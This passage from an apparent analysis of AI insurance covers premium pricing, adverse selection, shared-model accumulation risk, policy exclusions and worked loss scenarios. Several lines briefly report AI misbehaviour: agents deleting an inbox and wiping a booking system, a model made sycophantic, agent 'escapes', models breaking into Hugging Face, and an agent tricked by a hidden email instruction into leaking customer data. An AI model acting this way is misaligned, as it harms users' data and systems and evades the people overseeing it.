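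In a 2023 hiring case, the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 after the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission alleged that its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The software did what someone had programmed it to do, so the company would have struggled to argue that the result was unintentional. The money also went to the rejected applicants, so a policy would cover it only if such payments counted as penalties.

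The closest match is Earnest Operations, a student lender that agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million in July 2025. The state's attorney general alleged that Earnest had failed to test its AI lending models properly for unfair effects on Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. The alleged failure was largely carelessness, which Beazley says it wants to cover. If legal fees had used up $200,000 of a $500,000 sublimit, insurance would have paid $300,000, or 12%, of the settlement. If the March policy's discrimination exclusion had still been in place, insurance might have paid nothing.

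## Pricing AI losses without a claims record

To set a premium, an insurer estimates how often clients will claim and how much each claim will cost. Multiplying the two gives the expected loss, the average yearly payout per policy. The insurer then adds its expenses, the cost of the capital it keeps for bad years, and a margin in case its estimates are wrong. The premiums and claim rates below are illustrative.

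Suppose an insurer sells AI shutdown cover with a $250,000 sublimit, and every claim reaches the sublimit, as the lender's six-day shutdown did. If 2% of clients claim each year, the expected loss is $5,000 a policy. But the 2% is little more than a guess, because the cover is new. If the true rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 8%, the expected loss could be anywhere from $1,250 to $20,000.

A cautious insurer would price above the middle estimate of 2%. If it thought rates of 0.5%, 2% and 8% were equally likely, the average would be 3.5%, because 8% is much further from 2% than 0.5% is. Using the average instead of the middle estimate raises the expected loss by $3,750, which the insurer could charge as a margin for uncertainty.

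| Part of the premium | Amount |
|---|---|
| Expected loss at a 2% claim rate | $5,000 |
| Margin for uncertainty | $3,750 |
| Cost of capital | $1,250 |
| Expenses, such as brokers' commission, at 20% of the premium | $2,500 |
| Premium | $12,500 |

If the true rate is 8%, the insurer loses $11,250 a year on each policy. If it is 0.5%, clients pay ten times their expected loss, and a rival that knew the true rate could charge them far less.

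Clients may not want to pay this much. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, surveyed 600 people who make or influence insurance decisions at companies in six countries. More than 90% saw a need for AI cover, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. For a company that pays $50,000 for cyber cover, 10% is $5,000, just enough to pay the expected loss at a 2% claim rate.

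Market conditions may also move the price away from the calculated premium. *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, notes that competition, the cost of reinsurance and insurers' appetite for risk all affect what clients pay. The paper finds it unclear whether the shortage of data makes cyber insurers charge too much or too little.

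### Why the claim rate is hard to find

An insurer with 1,000 clients could narrow the range quickly, since a 0.5% rate would produce about 5 claims in a year and an 8% rate about 80. New products usually start smaller. With 100 policies and no claims in the first year, the insurer could safely rule out 8%, but a true rate of 2% would still produce no claims in about 13% of years. The insurer would need about 150 policies without a claim to be 95% confident that the rate was below 2%, and about 600 to be as confident that it was below 0.5%.

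The loss rate may change before the insurer has learned it. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that the length of task an AI agent can complete without help doubles roughly every four months. At that pace, a client's agents could handle tasks eight times as long at the end of a one-year policy as at the start. Older cyber claims have also become a poorer guide to future losses. According to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market*, attackers took more than two years on average to exploit a newly disclosed software flaw in 2018, but about ten hours in 2026.

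Claims can rise even as AI becomes more reliable. Trout and colleagues compare an index of AI incidents, which doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, with an index of AI use, which grew about 4.5-fold a year. Incidents per use fell by about 80% over the two years, but a client whose use kept pace with the index would still have had twice as many incidents each year. If shutdowns followed the same pattern, a 2% claim rate would become 4% by the first renewal, and the expected loss would be $10,000. Trout and colleagues warn that their data are too noisy for strong conclusions. Still, insurers would do well to base the premium partly on how much a client uses AI, because that use might quadruple while the client's revenue hardly changes.

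Lawsuits provide some record of AI failures. CSIS cites figures from Testudo Global, a specialist AI insurer, showing that American lawsuits over generative AI grew by 137% between 2024 and 2025. Court records help insurers price liability cover, but a company that quietly switches off a model for six days leaves no such record. Public databases of AI incidents rarely give the cost, and a company may not know it has had an incident, because a faulty agent can keep producing plausible but wrong results.

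Investigators may struggle to explain even an obvious failure. The Casualty Actuarial Society describes how an OpenClaw agent deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta Superintelligence Labs. It was hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent had done and why, because such agents leave few records and may behave differently each time. An insurer with several such claims would know what they cost, but not whether they had the same cause.

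Insurers' own claims files are probably the best evidence, but insurers mostly keep them private. Several large cyber insurers set up CyberAcuView in 2021 to analyse their pooled data, and they could do the same for AI. They would first have to label AI claims consistently. RAND found that most insurers do not mention AI losses in their filings, which suggests that many may not do this yet. If so, an outage caused by an AI agent could be recorded as an ordinary system failure.

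### What underwriters use instead

One substitute is the record of similar losses that didn't involve AI. Trout and colleagues point out that a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted text creates much the same legal risk as an employee who does so. For shutdowns, an insurer could look at how long companies take to recover from a bad software update and how much they lose each day. Beazley has covered system failures and some voluntary shutdowns for years, so it should have useful evidence on the size of a claim, but it will have much less on how often clients switch off faulty AI.

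Testing the AI can help estimate that frequency. Munich Re, for example, uses a model's error rate to price its aiSure cover, according to Jia and colleagues. For the lender, a more useful measure would be how often the AI crosses the threshold that counts as a malfunction. Suppose an insurer runs the loan-approval AI through 200 simulated months, with different interest rates and applicants, and it crosses the threshold in four of them. That is 2% a month, or about 22% a year. But four failures are too few for a precise estimate, and the true annual chance could easily be from 6% to 46%. The estimate would also be wrong if real months differed much from the simulated ones.

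Underwriters can also use red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail, to find out how bad a loss could get. This matters less for shutdown cover with a sublimit, because the sublimit already caps the insurer's payout.

Benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, are cheaper but less informative. Two lenders could build on the same model, and so have the same benchmark scores, even if only one of them checks the model's decisions. Trout and colleagues consider benchmarks useful for a first look at a client but less useful for setting the client's price. Risk & Insurance reports that the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re also found that benchmarks fall short of what insurers need.

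*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes pricing an agent's risk from its traces, the records it leaves of individual tasks. An agent may complete thousands of tasks in a month, so an insurer could learn much faster from traces than from annual policies. But a rare and expensive failure might not appear in any of the traces.

Insurers have sometimes priced a new technology fairly well with very little data. Early insurers of nuclear power expected about one serious incident in every 400 reactor-years. According to Trout and colleagues, a later study found this was the right order of magnitude, while a government report from the same period had estimated one in 20,000. But an estimate of the right order of magnitude can still be three times too low. The $12,500 premium for shutdown cover breaks even at a claim rate of 3.5%, so it would lose money if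 the true rate were 6% instead of 2%. Nuclear insurers also sent engineers to inspect the reactors, which changed much more slowly than AI does.

### Which clients buy the cover

A correct average rate can still produce the wrong premium if the riskiest clients are the most likely to buy, which economists call adverse selection. Unlike moral hazard, adverse selection concerns how risky clients are before they buy.

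Suppose 950 of the insurer's 1,000 clients are careful and have a 1% chance of claiming each year. The other 50 have a 21% chance, about the same as the lender's chance of a fault. The average is 2%, so the insurer charges everyone $12,500. That price is five times a careful client's expected loss of $2,500, but less than a quarter of a risky client's expected loss of $52,500.

If 600 of the careful clients leave because they find the cover too expensive, the insurer can expect 14 claims from the remaining 400, a rate of 3.5%, and only breaks even. If more careful clients leave, it has to raise the premium, which gives the others a reason to leave too. It might eventually have only the 50 risky clients, each of which would have to pay more than $50,000 for at most $250,000 of cover.

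There is some evidence that adverse selection could happen with AI insurance. In the survey by Jia and colleagues, companies that used generative AI more often, or had experienced a severe failure, wanted insurance more than others did. But adverse selection depends on differences the insurer can't see, and an insurer can ask how often a client uses AI and charge for it. The survey also measured what companies said they wanted, which may differ from what they buy.

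The hidden differences could be large. Trout and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted books and other texts from several companies' models. The models were similar in ability and age, but the results varied widely, apparently because the companies had installed different safeguards.

Adverse selection would be a smaller problem if Beazley added the shutdown cover to every cyber policy automatically, because a careful client couldn't drop it without also giving up its ransomware insurance. If clients have to request the endorsement and pay extra, Beazley should expect more requests from those at higher risk of a shutdown.

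### When many clients use the same model

So far, each client's chance of a claim has been independent of every other client's. With 1,000 such clients and a 2% claim rate, the insurer expects 20 claims a year, costing $5 million. The standard deviation, which measures how much the number typically varies from year to year, is √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 4.4 claims. In roughly 19 years out of 20, the insurer would receive between 11 and 29 claims. 29 claims would cost $7.25 million, which is less than the $12.5 million the insurer collects in premiums.

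Now suppose 40% of the clients depend on the same AI model, and it develops a fault so serious that they all switch it off. The insurer receives 400 claims at once and owes $100 million, equal to eight years of premiums. This is accumulation risk, the risk that one cause produces claims on many policies.

Insurers normally make their results steadier by selling more policies. If 10,000 clients had independent losses, the standard deviation of the number of claims would fall from 22% of the expected number to 7%. But if 40% of the clients still shared a model, its failure would produce 4,000 claims and cost $1 billion.

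If the shared model had a 1% chance of failing each year, the failure would add only $1,000 to the expected loss on each policy, but the capital to cover it would cost much more. If the insurer had to keep $100 million available and pay investors 8% a year for it, each client's share would be $8,000, instead of the $1,250 in the original premium. The total premium would rise from $12,500 to about $22,200. A large insurer could charge less, because the same capital can also support other types of insurance, such as hurricane cover, that are unlikely to have large losses in the same year.

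The 40% figure is plausible. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together supply more than 80% of the market for models that businesses build on, according to Trout and colleagues. Each company offers several models, which may fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup from another provider. A client that could switch models within a few hours might be running again before its waiting period ends.

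A shared model can also go wrong without going offline. In 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because the model had become too flattering and could reinforce users' delusions. Many companies using such a model to advise customers might reasonably have switched it off that same week. The insurer's payout could depend on how quickly the provider acted, since clients might have no claim if the provider withdrew the model before they switched it off.

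Beazley's regulatory cover has the same problem. If a court ruled that a popular hiring tool broke the law, regulators could open investigations into hundreds of companies that used it. Trout and colleagues note that unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring parts of American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s.

### How insurers contain a shared failure

The $250,000 sublimit already greatly reduces the insurer's potential loss. If all 400 clients had a thirty-day shutdown like the lender's, each would lose $1.8 million, or $1.72 million after the waiting period and retention. With the sublimit, the insurer would owe $100 million instead of $688 million, and the clients would bear the difference.

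An insurer could also limit how many of its clients depend on one model. If it capped that share at 20%, the shared failure would cost $50 million. The insurer would have to know which models its clients use, and some clients may not know themselves because the AI is built into software they rent. *KYND warns insurers of growing hidden AI accumulation risk* (Mixides, 2026) reports KYND's warning that companies often introduce AI tools without telling their insurers. KYND benefits from this concern because it sells risk information to insurers, but the concern seems reasonable.

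Reinsurance passes part of the loss to another insurer. Suppose the insurer pays the first $20 million of a shared failure and a reinsurer pays the other $80 million. The reinsurer might charge $3 million a year, much more than its expected loss of $800,000 but less than the $6.4 million it would cost the insurer to hold the capital itself. The arrangement works if the reinsurer's other risks are unrelated. If it sold the same cover to ten insurers whose clients all used the same model, it would owe $800 million after one such failure.

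Cyber insurers already pass about half their premiums to reinsurers, according to Trout and colleagues. CSIS argues that pooling risk this way would not work for the failure of a widely used AI model, which it compares to terrorism or a pandemic. It wants the federal government to share the cost of the worst AI catastrophes.

The most drastic remedy is to exclude losses that start with the model's supplier. Trout and colleagues recommend this for now, and it could reduce the $100 million bill to almost nothing. But it would remove much of the cover's value for a client that rents its AI. It is also hard to apply fairly. If the lender's rented model starts approving bad loans, the fault might lie in the model, the lender's instructions, or both, and without detailed logs it may be impossible to tell. Beazley has not said publicly whether its endorsements exclude suppliers' failures.

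### Nine tests of insurability

In 1982, Baruch Berliner proposed nine criteria for deciding whether a private insurer can cover a risk. In a 2025 study for the Geneva Association, Jia and colleagues applied them to generative AI, which produces text, images and other content.

| Criterion | What it requires | Difficulty with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by chance | It is hard to tell whether failures are random if nobody checks the output systematically |
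| Maximum possible loss | The insurer can afford the worst case | One failure could disrupt many companies |
| Average loss | A typical loss is moderate | Fines and damaged reputations could make typical losses large |
| Loss frequency | Losses are common enough to estimate | Data are scarce, but should be sufficient in the medium term |
| Information asymmetry | The client does not know much more than the insurer | Insurers struggle to check how clients manage their AI |
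| Adequate premiums | The price covers the cost and clients can afford it | Uncertainty raises the price, especially for small companies |
| Acceptable limits | The policy pays enough to be worth buying | Insurers may offer only low limits |
| Public policy | The cover fits society's values | Policymakers may object to insurance for harmful or biased content |
| Legal permissibility | The law allows the cover | Laws on AI, copyright and liability are still changing |

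According to Jia and colleagues' summary of the research, the most serious problems are with maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry. CSIS instead lists loss frequency as a failure in place of average loss, and says in one passage that five other criteria are under strain and in another that six are. The original study gives a more optimistic view of frequency and describes some difficulty under all nine criteria. It also describes its ratings as subjective and open to debate, so the exact count shouldn't carry much weight.

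A sublimit like the one in the example would largely solve the first two of these problems for a single policy, because no claim could exceed $250,000. But it would make the cover less acceptable to a client that could lose millions, and it wouldn't help the insurer see how the client manages its AI.

Jia and colleagues consider traditional AI, which makes predictions or sorts things into categories, relatively insurable because its tasks are narrower and its failures more predictable. The lender's model would probably count as traditional if it only estimates the chance of default. A chatbot that discusses loans with the same lender's customers would be harder to insure.

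Voluntary shutdowns are also unusual as insured losses because the lender can choose when to switch off its AI, unlike a factory owner hit by a flood. The lender might wait for a quiet week or the day before a planned upgrade. Requiring a genuine malfunction makes the loss depend partly on chance again, which gives the insurer another reason to define "malfunction" carefully.

### A new risk or a worse version of an old one

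Insurers disagree about whether AI creates new risks or only amplifies known cyber risks. QBE's Serene Davis takes the second view, and Munich Re has said something similar. Currat and colleagues quote Munich Re's statement that "AI risks currently covered under traditional cyber policies are manageable" and report that it saw no need for broad exclusions at this stage.

CyberCube, which sells cyber risk models, challenged this approach in an April 2026 report. According to Insurance Times (2026), the company suggests that insurers treat AI as a multiplier of existing threats instead of a distinct class of risk, and that their models may need fundamental changes. It argues that AI lets attackers move from a break-in to serious disruption so quickly that a company's losses may depend more on its ability to recover than on its defences.

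That could change what underwriters ask, but a faster ransomware attack isn't a new kind of loss. CyberCube's point about concentration is stronger. It expects more losses to happen together as more companies rely on a few AI providers for automated decisions. Even this has a precedent, because cyber insurers have modelled failures of the large cloud companies for years.

The case for treating AI as a new kind of risk is stronger when the client's own AI causes the loss. Trout and colleagues write that "Agentic AI isn't just more cyber". An attacker can take over an AI agent by giving it written instructions, much as a fraudster can trick an employee with an email. But unlike a company's employees, every copy of an agent can change its behaviour at once after an update. Several QBE employees co-wrote the study, which carries a disclaimer that authorship doesn't imply their employers' endorsement.

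Pricing depends most on whether the insurer has an existing claim rate to start from. If 1% of its clients claim for ransomware each year and it thinks AI will increase attacks by half, it can charge for a 1.5% claim rate. The adjustment may be wrong, but the 1% comes from real claims. Insurers have no comparable record of companies switching off faulty AI. Treating AI as an amplifier of existing risks therefore suits the attacks that Beazley's clarifying endorsement addresses, but is much less helpful for pricing voluntary shutdowns.

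RAND's finding about insurers' filings doesn't settle the argument. An insurer might not mention AI because it sees AI as one more tool for criminals, or because it hasn't thought about AI at all.

The disagreement affects how worrying silent cover is. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent, and they describe it as unpriced. They took the figure from another source. It covers only AI agents, although PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* applies it to AI in general.

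Rosanes notes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which led the study, certifies and insures AI agents. The company stands to gain if businesses lose confidence in their ordinary policies. PYMNTS reports that some people in the industry called its warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new AI insurance. Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of the company, said that legal liabilities had held back the use of AI at larger companies. Even if he is right, that doesn't show that the exposure is as large or as badly priced as the study suggests.

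Insurers' premiums sometimes reflect silent exposure. A cyber insurer's recent claims include some attacks by criminals who used AI, so its premiums partly account for them. But those claims probably include very few losses caused by AI agents that nobody told to attack, such as the agent that wiped Halden's booking system.

If 1% of clients had a $1 million loss like Halden's each year, the expected annual loss would be $10,000 a policy. If the policy didn't say whether it covered such losses, and the insurer successfully disputed half the claims, it would pay an average of $5,000. Confirming the cover would raise that to $10,000. An insurer that confirms this cover without raising its premium must think that such losses are very rare, or that it would have had to pay for them anyway.

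## Exclusions, specialist policies and the gaps between them

An insurer that can't or doesn't want to price AI losses can exclude them from its policies. Many American insurers are preparing to do this in general liability insurance, which pays when a business injures someone, damages their property or causes certain other harms, such as libel. A company could therefore gain AI cover from Beazley and lose some from its liability insurer in the same year.

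The standard exclusions come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the forms that most American general liability insurers base their policies on. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that in January 2026 ISO introduced optional endorsements excluding harm "arising out of" generative AI. ISO defines generative AI broadly, as a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data and can create content or responses, such as text, images or code.

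*Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) briefly describes the three endorsements from Verisk, ISO's parent company.

| Endorsement | Policy section it changes | Harm from generative AI that it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
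| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

Personal and advertising injury includes libel and copying someone else's work in an advertisement. The products section covers harm from goods a company has sold or work it has finished. If Halden Parcels' chatbot wrote a slogan that copied a rival's, either of the first two endorsements would remove the cover. If the chatbot's advice led to a fire, CG 40 48 would leave cover for the damage in place, so a buyer has good reason to ask which form the insurer uses.

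### How far "arising out of" reaches

Many American courts require only a loose causal link for one thing to "arise out of" another. In *Mount Vernon Fire Insurance v Creative Housing* (1996), a person attacked in a building sued its owner for failing to keep it safe. The owner's policy excluded claims based on assault. New York's highest court held that the exclusion applied even though the owner was not accused of assaulting anyone, because there would have been no claim without the assault. The court saw no significant difference between "based on" and "arising out of".

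An AI exclusion could work the same way. Suppose a manager at Halden asks a chatbot to shorten the depot's safety notice, then accidentally deletes a warning about forklifts while copying the text. A forklift hits a visitor. The chatbot made no mistake, but the insurer could argue that the accident wouldn't have happened if the manager had left the old notice alone. Halden could reply that the manager might have made the same slip while shortening the notice by hand. Courts usually read unclear exclusions in the policyholder's favour, so Halden might well win, but the dispute could be long.

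Some insurers word their exclusions more broadly. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes an exclusion for claims "in any way involving" the policyholder's use of generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley goes further with an exclusion it calls "absolute". According to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, Berkley intends it for directors and officers (D&O), errors and omissions (E&O), and fiduciary liability policies, the last of which cover people who manage employee benefit plans. The exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence".

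*AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), a presentation to a Lloyd's Market Association forum, sets out an absolute exclusion with the same opening words. The exclusion applies to AI use "by any person or entity", so Halden could ban AI from its offices and still lose cover. It also lists failure to detect content that someone else made with AI, poor staff training on AI, promises made by a chatbot, and breaches of AI law.

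The table compares the three wordings as if each were in the same policy. The answers are judgments based on the wording alone, and a court could disagree.

| What happened at Halden | "Arising out of" generative AI | "In any way involving" Halden's use of generative AI | "Any actual or alleged use" of AI by anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives dangerous advice and a customer is hurt | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
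| A manager deletes a warning from text that a chatbot shortened | Disputed | Probably excluded | Probably excluded |
| A cleaner ignores a sensible rota that a chatbot wrote, and a visitor slips | Probably covered | Disputed | Disputed |
| An intruder gets in with an AI-written email and hurts a visitor | Disputed | Covered | Excluded |

The definition of AI matters as much as the causal link. A model that estimates a borrower's chance of default probably isn't generative, although an insurer could argue that a score is a "response" under ISO's definition. Jones Day's *Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026) quotes the start of Berkley's definition, which matches a specimen in Hopkins' presentation. The specimen's definition includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, recommendations or decisions. The lender's model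 clearly fits this definition, and an ordinary spam filter probably does too.

CSIS points out that the word "alleged" lets the exclusion apply when a claimant merely asserts that AI was involved. A claimant who hopes to collect from the defendant's insurer therefore has a reason to leave AI out of the complaint, even if AI caused the harm. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* calls the broader problem "classification risk", because cover can depend on how a claimant frames the claim.

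### How many insurers have exclusions

CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed AI exclusions with American state regulators in 2026. It also cites The Information's 23 April report that regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies.

These figures count requests, not policies. Phillips (2026) notes in *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot* that some of the insurers have not used their exclusions, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, told Jergler that she expects the filings to lead to adoption soon. The figures also omit some exclusions, because insurers in the surplus lines market, which handles unusual risks, generally don't need approval for their wording.

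CSIS describes a table, based on work by the broker Aon, that compares 14 AI risks with eight types of corporate insurance. Of its 112 cells, 90 are marked "Excluded", 9 "Limited" and 13 "Available". This count overstates the retreat, because most risks belong in only one or two types of policy, with or without AI. A better measure would be the number of risks that no type of policy covers. CSIS says that there are some.

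More exclusions may follow. In July, ISO confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents. OpenAI acknowledged eleven days later that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

### Insurers that add cover

CFC, a specialist insurer based in London, has taken the opposite approach. In June 2026, it announced that it would add explicit AI wording to seven policies, including tech E&O, cyber, media and management liability (which includes D&O) (CFC, 2026). It said the wording would address made-up answers, AI-generated content and "model drift", the gradual loss of accuracy that makes a malfunction hard to date. In July, CFC (2026) explained that its media policy can still pay for claims such as defamation when AI helped to create the content.

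CFC extended the wording to its cyber cover for financial institutions in September, on the same day that Beazley confirmed its own AI cover. It then added AI wording to its intellectual property policy. Insurance Post reported this under the headline *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* (McGee, 2026). The intellectual property change did come after Beazley's announcement, but CFC's wider programme began almost three months before it.

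Other insurers sell separate AI policies. The table draws mainly on CSIS's account of the market.

| Insurer or product | What leads to a payment | Highest reported limit | Conditions or intended clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's aiSure | The AI performs worse than an agreed standard | Not given | Munich Re and the client agree the measure in advance |
| Armilla | The AI underperforms, gives inaccurate answers or breaks regulations | $25 million | Not given |
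| Testudo | Someone brings a legal claim over the client's generative AI | Not given | Medium-sized and large companies |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | Losses involving AI agents | $50 million | Agents must meet the company's safety standard |

Munich Re's aiSure, on sale since 2018, is the closest product to Beazley's shutdown cover. It could pay if the loan-approval AI fell below the agreed accuracy, even if the lender left it running, whereas Beazley's endorsement requires the lender to switch it off. Munich Re has also evaluated and insured a mortgage-screening tool, a case similar to the lender's.

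Testudo wouldn't pay for the lender's shutdown, because nobody has sued. Its chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, told Ross (2026) that it can quote a price within an hour from broad facts about the client's business, its application and its AI model's supplier. That leaves little time to examine how the client has installed and tested its AI. Testudo also monitors American lawsuits to see where liability is emerging.

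Large limits don't guarantee suitable cover. AXA XL's 2024 endorsement for generative AI, for example, applies only to companies that develop or deploy their own models, not to those that use services such as ChatGPT. CSIS observes that this leaves out the customers most likely to need it. An insurer can examine a client's own model much more easily than one the client rents and can't inspect.

### Where AI losses belong

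Insurers that exclude AI argue that they never charged for covering it. According to CSIS, the reinsurance broker Lockton Re wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks". AIG described generative AI in its filing as a "wide-ranging technology" and said related claims would probably increase. Lyons adds that AI can repeat one mistake thousands of times. For example, a badly adjusted camera system on a production line could approve a whole run of defective goods before anyone noticed.

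Supporters of exclusions also point to cyber insurance, where insurers first removed computer-related losses from ordinary policies and then sold separate cover for them. They see an exclusion as the first step towards a properly priced policy. But CSIS notes that cyber insurance took about twenty years to mature, which is too long for a company that needs AI cover next year.

Supporters of extending existing policies argue that AI mostly changes how familiar losses happen. Nick Line, CFC's chief underwriting officer, calls it "an accelerant of existing risk". In Snape's *You can’t really separate them* (2026), HSB's head of cyber similarly argues for keeping AI-powered attacks in cyber policies.

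John Doyle, the chief executive of the broker Marsh, said in October that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) also quotes Doyle's colleague Nick Studer, who said it would be "impossible to unbundle" AI from the causes of many losses. Studer was open to the possibility that some risks are wholly unique to AI, but wasn't certain that any are. Marsh makes money by arranging insurance, so it has an interest in keeping policies broad. Doyle also said there have been few claims so far, which could support the case for exclusions because it leaves insurers with little to base a price on.

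Sellers of separate policies say that ordinary insurers are, in Lewin-Smith's words, "silently covering a risk that they don't really understand". A specialist insurer can ask better questions and charge accordingly. A separate policy also has its own limit, so a large AI claim wouldn't use up the cover for a ransomware attack. But insurers could dispute which policy applies. If AI and an employee both contributed to an accident, each insurer could blame the part that the other one covers.

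The strongest argument for exclusion is that AI could cause losses for many clients at once. Removing cover for one manager's mistake with a safety notice does not address that risk. An exclusion or cap for the failure of a shared model would address the insurers' stated worry much better than an exclusion for any use of AI. Studer's objection is therefore persuasive against the broadest wordings, but less so against a narrow clause like this.

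### Why cyber and liability insurers differ

Cyber insurers risk less than other insurers by naming AI in their cover, because they already pay for attacks in which criminals use it and usually exclude bodily injury and most property damage. So when Beazley confirms that it covers AI-driven attacks, it isn't agreeing to pay for injuries caused by a chatbot's advice. Independent Agent's *Artificial Intelligence Exclusions Are Creeping into Insurance* finds that the broad AI exclusions are appearing mainly outside cyber policies, including in employment, D&O and crime insurance.

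General liability claims can also take longer to emerge than cyber claims. A cyber insurer often learns about an outage within days and can change its terms at the next renewal. Most general liability policies cover injuries that happen during the policy period, even if the injured person sues years later. A liability insurer that underprices AI risk in 2026 could still be receiving claims for that year in 2030, but couldn't raise the premium retroactively.

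General liability insurers also know less than cyber insurers about their clients' AI. CSIS cites a 2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey which found that insurers collected little data on AI use when they sold policies. Cyber underwriters already ask about computer systems and can add a few questions about AI. General liability insurers would have to change their questions more, because they focus mainly on physical hazards such as wet floors and faulty ladders.

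An insurer's appetite for risk clearly matters too. Like cyber liability policies, D&O policies generally cover claims made during the policy period, yet Berkley wants to exclude AI from them while CFC adds it.

### Whether falling prices encourage broader cover

Competition could also explain why cyber insurers add AI cover. If prices are falling, an insurer may prefer to improve its policy wording rather than offer another discount.

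Beazley's cyber premiums fell by 8% to $848 million in the first nine months of 2025, according to Assured's *FT claims Beazley is pulling back from the cyber insurance market* (2025). The fall could reflect lower prices, less insurance sold, or both. Adrian Cox, then Beazley's chief executive, told analysts that the company was willing to let its American cyber business shrink to protect its margins. Beazley denied that it was "pulling back" and said it was maintaining discipline in response to unsustainable North American prices.

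An insurer that won't match its rivals' prices has a particular reason to offer something they don't. Dyson (2026) reported in July that cyber insurers in general were broadening cover and adding features to win and keep customers as prices fell. Marsh's Serena France-Hayhurst said British cyber prices had fallen by an average of 7% in the first quarter, and by 19% for companies with revenues of £1 billion to £5 billion. American prices were almost flat.

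In September, *Cyber rates keep falling* (Snape, 2026) described American prices as still declining but perhaps near their floor. By 8 December they had levelled off, according to *US cyber rates plateau after 13 quarters of decline* (Rosanes, 2026), and S&P Global Ratings thought they might rise in the second half of 2027. European prices remained under pressure, so competition on policy wording should be strongest there. Beazley hasn't said publicly where it sells the two new endorsements.

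Offering generous wording instead of a discount is tempting but risky for an insurer, because it sees the cost of a discount at once but may take years to discover the cost of the wording. In a hypothetical case, a 7% discount on a cyber policy with a $50,000 premium costs the insurer $3,500 a year. Adding shutdown cover with a $250,000 sublimit for free would cost the same on average if 1.4% of clients made a full claim each year. The extra cover would cost less than the discount if the true rate were lower, but $20,000 a year if it were 8%.

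Price can't be the whole explanation. Commercial insurance prices worldwide fell by 5% in the third quarter of 2026, the ninth quarterly fall in a row (Hemenway, 2026, *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization*). Liability insurers were filing AI exclusions during the same period, although prices for some types of insurance may have risen even as the average fell. After the summer's agent escapes, cyber insurers also had a reason unrelated to price to review their wording. Competition probably made Beazley more willing to add cover, but there is no direct evidence that it caused the September launch.

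### Four AI losses at one company

According to Hinton, the September report by AXA XL and S-RM names four AI loss scenarios: a deepfake payment fraud, a data breach, a defective output that harms someone else, and an outage at an AI provider. Chubb's *AI Risk Manager Guide* lists cyber, crime, tech E&O and general liability among the policies that AI incidents may trigger, but a company may not have bought them all.

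Suppose Halden has a $5 million cyber policy with Beazley's three AI endorsements, and a general liability policy with CG 40 47. The cyber policy otherwise uses the wording of the British Kendo Association's March 2026 policy, with Halden's larger limits, a single $25,000 retention for each event and a $500,000 sublimit for suppliers' outages. The amounts are illustrative.

| Scenario | Halden's loss | Cyber policy pays | General liability policy pays | Halden bears |
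|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake payment fraud | $600,000 | Nothing, unless Halden bought eCrime cover | Nothing | $600,000 |
| Data breach | $1.3 million | $1.275 million, or less if a cap applies | Nothing | At least $25,000 |
| Defective output injures someone | $800,000 | Nothing | Nothing, unless Halden defeats the exclusion | Up to $800,000 |
| AI provider's outage | $480,000 | $455,000, if the supplier clause applies | Nothing | At least $25,000 |

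In the first case, criminals imitate Halden's finance director on a video call and persuade an employee to send them $600,000. Beazley's policy can cover fraudulent instructions, but only if the client buys the eCrime section, which the Kendo Association did not buy. Without that section, Halden wouldn't be covered even if the policy had a clause confirming that the use of AI doesn't affect cover. With eCrime cover and a $250,000 sublimit, Halden would still bear $350,000. The general liability policy wouldn't pay even without its AI exclusion, because it covers what Halden owes to others and not its own stolen money. A separate crime policy might pay if it has no AI exclusion.

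The data breach is the best insured. Suppose a hidden instruction in an email tricks Halden's AI agent into sending customers' details to a stranger. The policy's definition of a data breach includes unauthorised disclosure and doesn't require anyone to break in. Beazley could argue that Halden authorised the agent to use the data, but Halden plainly didn't authorise the disclosure. The cost includes $200,000 for the immediate response, $400,000 for customers' claims, and $700,000 for a regulatory investigation and an insurable fine. The ordinary regulatory clause covers the last item up to the full limit. If Beazley applied a $500,000 cap for AI-related investigations, as in its April draft, Halden would collect about $200,000 less.

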